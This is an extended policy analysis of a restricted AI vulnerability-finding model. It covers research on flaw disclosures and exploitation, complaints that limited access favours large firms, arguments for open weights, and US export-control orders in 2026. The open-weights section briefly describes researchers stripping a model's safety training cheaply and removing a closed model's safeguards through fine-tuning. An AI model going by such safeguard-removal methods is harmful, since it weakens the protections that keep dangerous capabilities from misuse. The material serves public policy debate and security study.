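Memory errors and missing permission checks both about doubled, so the increase did not come only from the flaws that are easiest for AI to find. An AI model can confirm a memory error by making the program crash. A missing permission check is harder to confirm, because the program runs normally and the model has to determine who should be allowed to do what.

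The firms also do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old flaws. A vendor usually reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, so a backlog would produce long gaps between reservation and publication. The median gap instead fell from 75 days to 22. Some firms may reserve a number only once the patch is ready, so the gap is a poor measure of repair time, but it is still good evidence against a backlog.

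Mosk measured repair times using reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws found by outside researchers to software makers and records the date. Relative to other vendors, firms with access fixed these flaws about as fast as before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package open-source software for users, also shipped fixes for flaws in these firms' products as quickly as before, typically within a day.

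This can be true despite the queue of unfixed open-source flaws, because Mosk could time only flaws that somebody had disclosed. The Zero Day Initiative normally publishes a flaw after the vendor ships a fix, so flaws still in a private queue do not appear in his data. His estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month for all thirteen firms, far fewer than the 10,000 serious flaws that partners found in the first weeks. He concludes that the shortage of people to fix flaws may mainly affect flaws that are still undisclosed.

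### Outside researchers moved to other software

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. When a company uses a powerful model to find its own flaws, these researchers have fewer left to report for payment. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited for at least one flaw published in 2024, and compared those who had worked mainly on the Glasswing firms' code with those who had not.

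After the launch, researchers who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than researchers with no such history, relative to their earlier records. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China. The chance that a researcher received credit for anything in a given month did not change. On this evidence, researchers moved to software where they did not have to compete with Mythos Preview, and firms without access gained some of the benefit.

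The percentages make the change look larger than it was, because most researchers report very few flaws. For the 981 researchers who had done more than half of their 2024 work on the Glasswing firms' code, the fall amounts to about one flaw every two years. Their reports on that code may already have been declining before April. Credits measure results rather than effort or income, so a researcher could have worked longer for less money and still look unaffected.

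Outsiders as a group roughly tripled their reports of flaws to the Glasswing firms, from 18 to 54 per firm per month, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. The firms' own security teams increased theirs from about 4 to 32. That second increase is the best evidence that access to Mythos Preview mattered, since those teams had the model. Most outsiders did not, so access does little to explain the increase in their reports. Better public models are a likelier reason, and they probably account for part of the overall increase as well.

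### Fewer exploited flaws as a share, but not in number

Within a month of publication, attackers had exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws disclosed before the launch. For flaws disclosed after the launch, this share fell by about 0.9 percentage points relative to the share for Chinese firms. The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting at publication fell by about 70%.

Suppose a group of firms discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them, or 1.4%, within a month. The firms then get a better tool and disclose 2,800 flaws. If attackers again exploit 14 within a month, the share falls by 0.9 points to 0.5%, but only because the firms disclosed more flaws. Their customers face as many exploited flaws as before.

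Something like this seems to have happened. The number of exploited flaws at the Glasswing firms did not change significantly compared with large firms outside China. It stayed at about 6.5 a month for the whole group, counting flaws that attackers exploited within three months of publication. How flaws are found also pushes the share down. Firms learn about many zero-days when someone notices an attack, whereas attackers usually haven't yet used the flaws that a model finds by reading code. Adding thousands of such flaws to the list makes zero-days a smaller part of it even if attackers don't change their behavior.

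If defenders were finding flaws before attackers could, the number of zero-days should eventually fall. Mosk saw no fall, but he points out that one would be hard to detect so soon. This is because attackers had developed most of the exploits they used between April and September before the launch, and the Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month between them.

The unchanged number of exploited flaws is still mildly reassuring, because disclosing more flaws could have helped attackers. They learn where to look from each disclosure, and many users are slow to install patches. An industry system that predicts exploitation rated the new flaws about as dangerous as the old ones, and the number with public exploit code rose by roughly two-thirds. Yet attackers did not exploit noticeably more flaws, perhaps because they can work on only so many at once and choose the most profitable.

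But this result is too imprecise to rule out a moderate rise or fall in exploited flaws, though it does rule out a doubling. It also covers only flaws disclosed by the end of May, because some of the firms in that comparison may have received Mythos Preview in June. It therefore leaves out the flaws disclosed from June to September, when the Glasswing firms disclosed almost three times as many a month as in April and May.

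### How good the comparison is

Anthropic chose partners whose software many people depend on, and such firms might have adopted other AI tools early and disclosed more flaws even without Mythos Preview. Mosk found no sign that their disclosures were already growing faster than other firms' in the months before they got the model. When he reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect, as he should have. The estimated increase stayed between 100% and 140% whichever one of the thirteen firms he left out.

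The result weakens further after accounting for Claude Opus 4.6, which became public in February but was also off limits to Chinese firms. When Mosk allowed for a separate change from February onwards, the increase he could attribute to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%. The 63% figure may be too low, because the launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March and he attributed that month's increase to Opus 4.6. But many partners had Mythos 5 from June, so the figures from then on do not measure Mythos Preview alone.

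Chinese firms are also an awkward comparison. They averaged less than one disclosed flaw a month, against 29 for a Glasswing firm, and two makers of cheap routers account for much of their total. Limiting the group to 27 well-known Chinese technology firms reduces the estimated increase to about 90%. Chinese law requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and forbids researchers to publish details before a fix is available. These rules date from 2021, so they cannot by themselves explain a change in April 2026. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened them after the launch and found none, although outsiders could not detect flaws that the authorities kept out of every public database.

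A temporary slowdown in record-keeping may also have affected the comparison. VulDB, an independent organisation, issues 44% of the CVE numbers for flaws in Chinese firms' products. It issued 172 of these in April but only 18 in July, and the number recovered in August. Chinese disclosures therefore looked low for part of the summer, although they still rose over the full six months.

Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe and Intel. This comparison showed a smaller increase of about 40%, with a margin of error from roughly no effect to a doubling. Another test, designed for small numbers of firms, suggests that an effect of zero is unlikely. The comparison with firms outside China ends in May, which probably explains much of the gap between 40% and 120%, because the difference from Chinese firms was also modest in April and May and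 grew later.

The group of 26 is supposed to contain only firms without access, but it includes Cloudflare, which Anthropic described as a partner in May. Cloudflare disclosed so few flaws that it hardly affects the result. But Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 unnamed organisations at launch, and if other firms in the group were among those organisations, the comparison understates the effect of access.

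Despite these problems, access probably had some effect, given how much the firms' own security teams increased their discoveries. But the problems make the size of the effect uncertain, and 120% is near the top of the range that the main method gives. The study is also a working paper, circulated before journal review, so other researchers may still find errors.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found a similar surge with a simpler method. In a 2 July analysis that Mosk cites, it counted high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 large technology firms, and the count spiked after Project Glasswing began. The surge is therefore less likely to depend on Mosk's choice of firms. The analysis is weaker evidence about the cause, because public models were improving during the same months.

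Both counts cover flaws only up to disclosure, and Mosk has no data on when users installed the fixes. When a company discloses and patches twice as many flaws, its customers have twice as many fixes to install.

### Attacks on firms without access

If Mythos Preview made the partners' software harder to attack, criminals might turn to companies that did not have it. There is little evidence either way. In the period Mosk used for his main comparison, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese firms' products within three months of publication, too few to reveal a trend, compared with 59 in the Glasswing firms' products. Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also took longer to appear. Among flaws disclosed before the launch that attackers went on to exploit, the median delay after publication was 175 days for Chinese products, while evidence for the Glasswing firms typically appeared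 on the day of publication. A shift towards Chinese firms that began in the summer of 2026 might therefore not show up until 2027.

Worldwide figures show no surge in exploited vulnerabilities so far. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) about VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, Garrity said that the number of CVEs had risen sharply but the number of exploited vulnerabilities was not growing from year to year. That half-year includes less than three months after the launch. The figures also count flaws rather than victims, and criminals can use a single flaw against thousands of companies.

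## Who is left out: the charge that restricted release concentrates capability

Even if criminals have not turned on the firms that lacked Mythos Preview, those firms spent months without a tool that some of their competitors had. Critics make four separate complaints about this:

- Protection goes to organisations that are already strong.
- Partners get an unfair advantage over their competitors.
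- The developer keeps using the unrestricted model itself and pulls further ahead.
- A private company makes a decision that affects everyone and does not have to answer for it.

These complaints rest on different evidence and call for different remedies. If Anthropic published exact criteria for choosing partners, for example, outsiders could hold it to account more easily, but a hospital without security staff would be no safer.

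### Protection for the strong

Two weeks after the launch, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, told a conference in Rome that every relevant institution needed access to Mythos because giving it only to some would distort competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

Anthropic's first choices fit his description. All twelve launch partners are based in the United States, as Mosk points out, and JPMorganChase was the only bank among them. Other large American banks got access to the model soon after. By mid-May they were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses it had found, according to a Reuters report that Insurance Journal (2026) cites.

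Banks in the euro area had no access to Mythos. On 21 April, The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) cited unnamed sources who expected European banks to get it within days or weeks. Three weeks later, Frank Elderson, who helps lead banking supervision at the European Central Bank (ECB), said the euro area's banks still lacked it. In that interview, the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), he told them not to wait. He wanted them to search for flaws with the AI tools they already had and to fix even minor ones immediately, because Mythos could combine several into a serious attack. *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Michael Theurer, the Bundesbank's chief supervisor, urged the European Commission and national governments to press Anthropic or the Trump administration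 for access.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited until September for access to Anthropic's Mythos. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups called for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Later that month, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for the model, Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported. Anthropic soon told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the Commission did not confirm until 10 September that the agency had Mythos 5, and Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported that ENISA still lacked the newer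 Mythos 5.1.

The Next Web contrasts this with OpenAI, which gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. But Astra was a public model, so the comparison is too favourable to OpenAI. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI opened to approved organisations on 10 August, is a fairer match for Mythos 5. OpenAI was still faster on that comparison, because ENISA also had GPT-5.6-Cyber by 10 September, according to Newman (2026) in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

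Indian organisations also asked for access early. Asia Insurance Post reports that the country's payments authority wanted to test its systems with Mythos alongside a few banks. One source doubted that it would be able to, because the model ran on tightly controlled servers in the United States and testing Indian data there could be difficult. Nasscom, India's technology industry body, asked to join Project Glasswing, according to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. By early June, fewer than ten Indian organisations had access, officials said in MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), and the country's big IT services companies were not among them. Those companies maintain software for clients around the world, so they seem to be strong candidates for access under Anthropic's own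 test of how many people an attack would affect.

Anthropic was not responsible for every delay. In late April, the White House opposed its plan to extend access to 120 companies, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The reported reason was a shortage of computing capacity. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that capacity was not a constraint.

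Companies controlled from China or Russia can't get the model. Anthropic already didn't offer its services to Russian firms, and in September 2025 it also barred companies with majority owners in unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. Mosk compares the effect to an export control, although a private company imposed it. The excluded firms include Lenovo, whose computers people use worldwide, so some of those who lose protection live in countries where Anthropic does business.

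Small American banks share much of their software with JPMorganChase and would have benefited from a warning about what it had found, but Anthropic's partners had signed non-disclosure agreements. ICBA, the association of American community banks, raised its members' concerns with the Treasury, the White House and partners in the project. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic to object to the agreements. On 18 May, his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) announced that the company had relaxed them. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* describes this as the first time JPMorganChase could formally share such findings with smaller banks.

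Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality, according to *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats* (Becker's Hospital Review). That is plausible, because companies don't want details of their unpatched flaws to circulate. But for six weeks the agreements also protected partners at the expense of other organisations that ran the same software.

Hospital executives noticed that the partner list seemed to include no healthcare organisations. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems push to be 'at the table' on Anthropic's Mythos*, Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida asked AI developers to bring in hospitals and makers of medical software as soon as possible. He also said that many hospitals have thin or negative profit margins, buy slowly, and can't easily shut down clinical systems to update them, obstacles that access alone would not remove.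 Brent Lamm of UNC Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, hoped suppliers would find the flaws and send updates quickly.

If suppliers do that, most hospitals don't need Mythos themselves, because a fix to Windows protects a rural hospital that installs it as well as it protects JPMorganChase. This is the best reply to the complaint that restricted release protects the strong. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' products had only public models in April, but they too use browsers and operating systems that the partners repaired.

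The reply works less well for systems that belong to one organisation. Microsoft's patches will not fix a payment program that a German bank wrote for itself, so the bank would need its own access, or someone else's help, to find the flaws in it. Hospitals also depend on old systems that will never be patched, as Glynn Stanton of Yale New Haven Health pointed out. A discovery elsewhere can even harm these hospitals, because attackers may learn from a public patch for the newer version about a flaw that the old one will always have.

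Anthropic widened access from about 50 organisations in April to about 200 in June, including some in healthcare, water and power, and in October it let individuals apply to use a Mythos model for defensive work. The complaint that restricted release concentrates capability was therefore much stronger in May than in November. But a head start helps defenders most before attackers have anything comparable, and in those months the model went mainly to large American companies.

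### An advantage over competitors

Madhavi Singh argues in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that Project Glasswing might break US competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements between firms that restrain trade, and Singh sees two ways the project could count as one. The partners exchange technical information privately, which might lead them to behave alike in the market. They also share access to a model that their competitors can't use, which a court might treat as a group boycott, a joint refusal to deal with other firms.

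Singh's main example is Google, which can repair its products before smaller rivals can repair theirs. Once attackers get a similar model, the rivals' products will be easier to attack than Google's. CrowdStrike, a security company and launch partner, has the same advantage over smaller security companies. Singh also objects that nobody has explained how Anthropic decided which companies operate critical infrastructure, or why Meta and Oracle were missing.

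Some partners have business ties to Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to its models, and Amazon and Google have also invested in the company and supply it with computing power. Their inclusion alone is poor evidence of favouritism, because a list of the companies whose software the most people depend on would also start with these three. An unexplained omission, such as that of Oracle, whose databases are widely used by large organisations, is slightly better evidence that Anthropic did not apply its criterion evenly.

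Singh's legal argument depends heavily on who excluded the others. A boycott requires an agreement, and if Anthropic alone chose the partners, it was choosing its own customers, which US law usually allows. No evidence has emerged that Google or CrowdStrike could veto a rival. But Anthropic says it consulted its existing partners before the June expansion, and if any of them used that consultation to keep out a competitor, Singh's argument would be much stronger.

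The browser example is also weaker than it looks, because Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla all compete with Google in browsers and all had Mythos Preview by May. Many smaller browsers are built on Google's open-source code and can take its fixes from there. Security companies are a better example, because customers pay them for skill, and exclusive use of the best model is an obvious selling point. In June, according to sources quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing*, Anthropic added Netskope and Rubrik, which specialise in cloud security and data management. This narrowed CrowdStrike's advantage, but a ten-person security firm still had no access.

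Mosk's study suggests that access helped partners find more flaws, but it doesn't show that it won them any customers. The exclusion also gave Anthropic's competitors an opportunity. Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* reports that OpenAI and the French company Mistral offered their models to organisations, such as European banks, that wanted Mythos and couldn't get it.

Competition authorities had worried about ties between AI developers and large technology companies long before Project Glasswing. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Nvidia. Nover's *A web of antitrust woes* reports that the CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, feared that companies controlling what AI developers need, such as computing power, would restrict access to protect themselves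 from competition. Civil-society groups including ARTICLE 19 (2024) urged the CMA to intervene, arguing that such partnerships give more power to companies that are already digital monopolies.

Shortly before the Mythos announcement, Barnett (2026) wrote in a University of Iowa law journal that he saw little reason for antitrust action at that stage. He argued that AI developers usually work with several large platforms at once, which makes it harder for any one platform to shut out its rivals.

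Project Glasswing reverses the situation that worried the CMA, because the scarce resource is the model and the AI developer controls it. Barnett's argument still applies to the large platforms, since Anthropic gave the model to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at the same time, and none of them could use it to shut out the other two. The argument applies much less to companies that did not get the model. Singh claims only that the project risks breaking the law, and no court has ruled on the question.

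### The developer's own use of the model

A developer that keeps a model from the public can still use it to write code and run experiments for its next model, while competitors work with weaker tools. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue for restricting the most capable models but accept that this concentrates capability.

Fable 5 gives the complaint some support, because its safeguards restrict work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic had safety reasons for this, but a rival developer that pays for Fable 5 can't use it freely for the kind of work where Anthropic's own researchers stand to gain most from it.

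The size of the advantage depends on how long the developer has exclusive access. Suppose a new model makes its research 20% faster, a figure invented for illustration. The developer would gain a little under two weeks on its competitors if it had the model to itself for nine weeks, the time between the announcements of Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and more than ten weeks if it had it for a year. The gain would be larger if the faster research produced a better model before the year was over.

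Several things reduce this advantage. Competitors have their own unreleased models, and OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on one important test within a month. Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI, had access to Mythos Preview from the start, although only for defensive work. A developer that holds back a model also gives up sales revenue that it needs to train the next one.

A public release would not remove the advantage either, because the developer's staff always have a model before its customers do. The complaint is therefore about internal use, and it is strongest when nobody outside the company gets the model. OpenAI reviews internal use and outside release separately, so its employees can work with a model that the public never sees. Anthropic's risk reports cover the dangers of some models in internal use. To judge the commercial advantage, outsiders would also need to know how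 long the staff had used a model before anyone else and how much it sped up their research.

### A public decision by a private company

Singh objects that Anthropic and its partners took on protecting everyone's infrastructure without government oversight, although their first duty is to shareholders and private owners. The best example of the problem is the non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic and its partners decided privately who could hear about dangerous flaws, and the many organisations running the same software had no say.

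They did have some influence afterwards. Anthropic changed the terms after Gottheimer's letter, which shows that a politician can get results without a new law. But this kind of accountability requires someone to learn of the problem and be important enough that the company listens. In May, Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson then said that the EU would have enforcement powers over AI developers from August and would use them to get access if needed, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got Mythos 5 the month after those powers took effect. The Commission has not said whether the pressure had anything to do with it, according to The Next Web.

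The complaint's one serious weakness is that Anthropic would also have been deciding alone if it had released Mythos Preview to everybody in April. Hospitals, banks and foreign governments would have had just as little say, and the release might have been harder to undo. Critics who care about accountability therefore need more than a less restrictive company. They need a process that covers every decision about a dangerous model, including the decision to publish it.

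### The case for open release

Supporters of open weights would rather no one controlled who can use a model. Toh and Jain name Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face among them, and list the benefits that any restriction has to outweigh. People can run an open-weight model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone, adapt it to neglected languages and specialised fields, and audit it independently. Small companies can build on it without depending on a few suppliers. A German bank could run it on its own payment software without asking Anthropic or the US government for permission.

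The main security argument for wider access is that more people would look for flaws. Mosk's data give this some support. After the launch, outside researchers who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code, and who had to rely on public models, reported fewer flaws in that code but more in other companies' software, which Mythos Preview had not reached. An organisation that knows its own unusual software may also find flaws that the Glasswing partners would not think to look for.

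Security chiefs at companies including Nvidia and Adobe made a related argument in June, after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the Miami Herald, they wrote that such curbs hold back people who find and fix flaws while other AI tools make attacks easier. They asked the government to lift its order and did not ask Anthropic to publish the weights. But their reasoning applies to any restriction on a model once attackers have something nearly as good.

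The usual answer is that attackers gain as well, and Toh and Jain add that the developer can't respond once the weights are public. Removing the safeguards is also cheap. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing. The developer's safety tests are then weak evidence of how the altered copies people use will behave. Other researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards by retraining it through the developer's own service, but in that case the developer can notice and cut them off.

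Having more people search for flaws would help less than advocates of openness assume, because open-source maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. An attacker needs only one usable flaw and has no backlog of reports to work through. Open weights also wouldn't make everyone equal, because a large bank could afford to run thousands of copies of a Mythos-class model at once, while a volunteer might struggle to run one.

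Even so, a 2024 US government report cited by Toh and Jain found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended watching for models that would change that conclusion. Mythos Preview is a good candidate, because it was much better at building exploits than anything attackers could download. The benefits of openness are easier to defend for weaker models, which Toh and Jain would leave open.

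### Fairer ways to share access

If some restriction is justified, the developer or somebody else still has to share out access. The main proposals help different people.

| Remedy | Who gains most | Who still loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Qualified applicants without connections to the developer | Organisations that can't meet the conditions |
| An independent body that decides | Competitors of the developer and its partners | Applicants from countries the body does not serve |
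| Access through security products | Organisations without specialist staff | Independent researchers, and those who can't afford the product |
| Funds for open-source maintainers | Everyone who uses the software | Organisations with flaws in their own private code |
| Levels based on capability and use | Users of less dangerous models | Most people who want the strongest models |

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards publishing the criteria for their trusted-access programmes. Applicants can now see what they lack, and critics can check whether the conditions are reasonable. But conditions such as certifications, client references and secure company devices are easiest for established firms to meet. A developer that applied them evenly could still end up with a list of large organisations.

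An independent body would address the conflict of interest more directly. The 2021 survey of foundation models proposed a neutral board. Toh and Jain want national AI safety institutes to set access levels for their own countries and an international standards body to coordinate them. Such a body would still depend on developers for much of its information about a new model. A national one would also have little reason to put foreign banks ahead of domestic ones, so it might not have helped the German banks in April.

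Singh suggests a more modest check that already exists, the business review letter. Companies can describe a planned collaboration to the US Department of Justice, which replies with a letter stating whether it would currently object. For Project Glasswing, the department could examine what information the partners share, how long they have exclusive access to the model, and whether they use it only for security or also to improve their products. The process can be quick, as it was during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the department issued several such letters to medical suppliers that wanted to work together on protective equipment. A letter does not rule out a later lawsuit, and the review covers only competition, so the department might not object to a partner list that includes no hospitals.

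Access through security products suits hospitals best, since they need fixes and warnings more than direct use of a model. Anthropic argues that the fastest way to reach defenders of hospitals and utilities is to build Mythos into tools they already run. These organisations still have to pay for the tools, which is an obstacle for a hospital that loses money. This arrangement is almost useless to independent researchers, who study other people's software in ways that a fixed product doesn't anticipate.

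Funding open-source maintainers helps the most people, because so many other products include their code. Anthropic's fund of $35 million in credits pays for patching widely used projects, automating repairs in ways other projects can copy, and developing designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic is starting with a small number of larger grants, so small projects will probably wait longest. The fund is about a third the size of the $100 million in credits that Anthropic promised the partners in Project Glasswing. Those partners include some of the richest companies in the world, although open-source foundations also share in the $100 million.

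Toh and Jain's proposal has three levels, and each has its own rules of access:

- **AI for Learning** covers models of deliberately limited ability, for students and the public. Anyone can download them anonymously.
- **AI for Exploration** covers stronger models for research and business. Users register, and the checks become stricter as the models become more capable.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations can use them, under their own names, and the weights stay private.

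A regulator would rate each system from 1 to 3 on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. The highest rating decides the level:

*level = max(capability, autonomy, field, purpose and safety)*

Suppose a simple system helps run a water treatment plant. It might score 1 for capability and 2 for autonomy, but it would score 3 for its field because a failure could endanger a whole town, so it belongs in the strictest level. A developer can't avoid this by describing the system as educational, because the stated purpose can raise the level but never lower it.

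Under this scheme's cautious rule, small water companies would face identity checks and record-keeping even for modest systems, though they are among the organisations that critics say restricted release neglects. Larger companies already have staff for that kind of work.

The scheme also leaves open the hardest choice, which is who should get access. That was the dispute over Mythos Preview in April 2026; hardly anyone who accepted restrictions would have denied that it belonged in the strictest level. Toh and Jain say access at that level should depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. A hospital group with old systems and weak security has a strong need but poor safeguards, while a large software company may have less need and excellent safeguards. Toh and Jain do not say which should come first.

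## When a government decides who gets access

Toh and Jain propose that a national institute decide who may use the most capable models. No US law gives an agency that job, but in June 2026 the US government began making some of these decisions. Within four weeks it announced a voluntary review of new models, issued an order that led Anthropic to shut off two models for every customer, and approved the first users of an OpenAI model.

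### The executive order of 2 June

In late April, the White House reportedly objected to wider access to Mythos Preview. The objection was not a legal order, and Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing soon afterwards, on 2 June.

On the same day, President Trump signed the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, and several other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and to choose those partners with officials.

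In the text, the 30 days come before the developer's first outside partners get the model, although several news reports said they come before public release. If Anthropic had followed the schedule in the text in the spring, Apple and Microsoft might have waited a month for Mythos Preview while the government had it.

The period was a compromise. An earlier draft allowed 90 days and some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). PPC Land (2026) points out that the review resembles a compulsory one from the Biden years, which the Trump administration revoked in January 2025.

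The order also addresses two problems that Project Glasswing exposed. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches, and it directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

According to the order, nothing in its section on new models authorises compulsory licensing. That limit applies only to that section, so officials could still use powers they already had under other laws. The Commerce Department used such powers ten days later.

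### The directive of 12 June

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Until further notice, Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to the wording quoted in News Times (2026). This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic turned off both models for all customers and left its older models running.

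Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic cannot tell a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco from the American at the next desk. It can estimate a user's location from the network address, but a virtual private network can disguise that location, and even an accurate location doesn't establish citizenship. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, adds that an American could pass the model's answers on to a foreigner.

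Business customers made the problem worse because many companies build Claude into their own software, and Anthropic can't tell who typed a request that comes from a company's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned these companies that the order could apply to their foreign employees and contractors even if they used the model only indirectly. Anthropic could perhaps have checked passports at a few hundred vetted partners if it had a few weeks. It could not do this for Fable 5, which it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

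### The return of Anthropic's models and the limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a partial return of Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give the model to organisations on a list, including their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick avoided the nationality problem by approving organisations instead of individuals, as Anthropic had done in Project Glasswing, but now he could change the list whenever he wanted.

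The version without safeguards on hacking came back first, while Fable 5, which had them, stayed off. This order made some sense, because officials could look into a hundred organisations but not everyone who might open an account and try to jailbreak Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. It also offered the government access to new models before release and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for restoring them and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal.

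In the meantime, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to partners the government approved. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that on 26 June the company released Sol to roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name, and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Sol became available to the public on 9 July.

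OpenAI's own rules did not require the restriction, since the company said that Sol did not cross its risk threshold. But Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that a source told CNN both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. The executive order did not require the restriction either. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that officials still had more than a month to design the voluntary review, and that OpenAI's executives pointed out that it did not exist yet.

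| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Anthropic's vetted partners | Not yet released |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Over 100 US institutions on the government's list | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 to 8 July | The public | Vetted partners | Approved customers |
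| From 9 July | The public | Vetted partners | The public |

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Export-control law lets the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the law. BIS uses an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. It often uses such letters to stop American firms selling chips or chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Applying one to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

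*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, discusses the two provisions that Lutnick cited. The first is meant to keep technology from the military intelligence services of countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. That is an odd basis for cutting off a Canadian engineer, and Lutnick did not name any military use he feared. The second comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security.

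The government can rely on either provision only if using a model counts as exporting it. For people inside the United States, Lutnick relied on the deemed export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the country as exporting it to that person's home country. According to the essay, Anthropic probably releases nothing of the kind, because the weights stay on the server. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

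The government could reply that access gives away the technology anyway, because a foreign laboratory can distil a model from enough of its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing source code from a compiled program. A skilled engineer can do that with much effort, yet BIS does not treat giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison works well for ordinary users but less well for distillation on the industrial scale that Anthropic complains of, though that would be a reason to stop mass collection of answers rather than to cut off everybody.

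Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggested that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter targeted the models and named no such items. A Biden-era rule would have provided a more direct route by putting model weights themselves on the list of controlled goods, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

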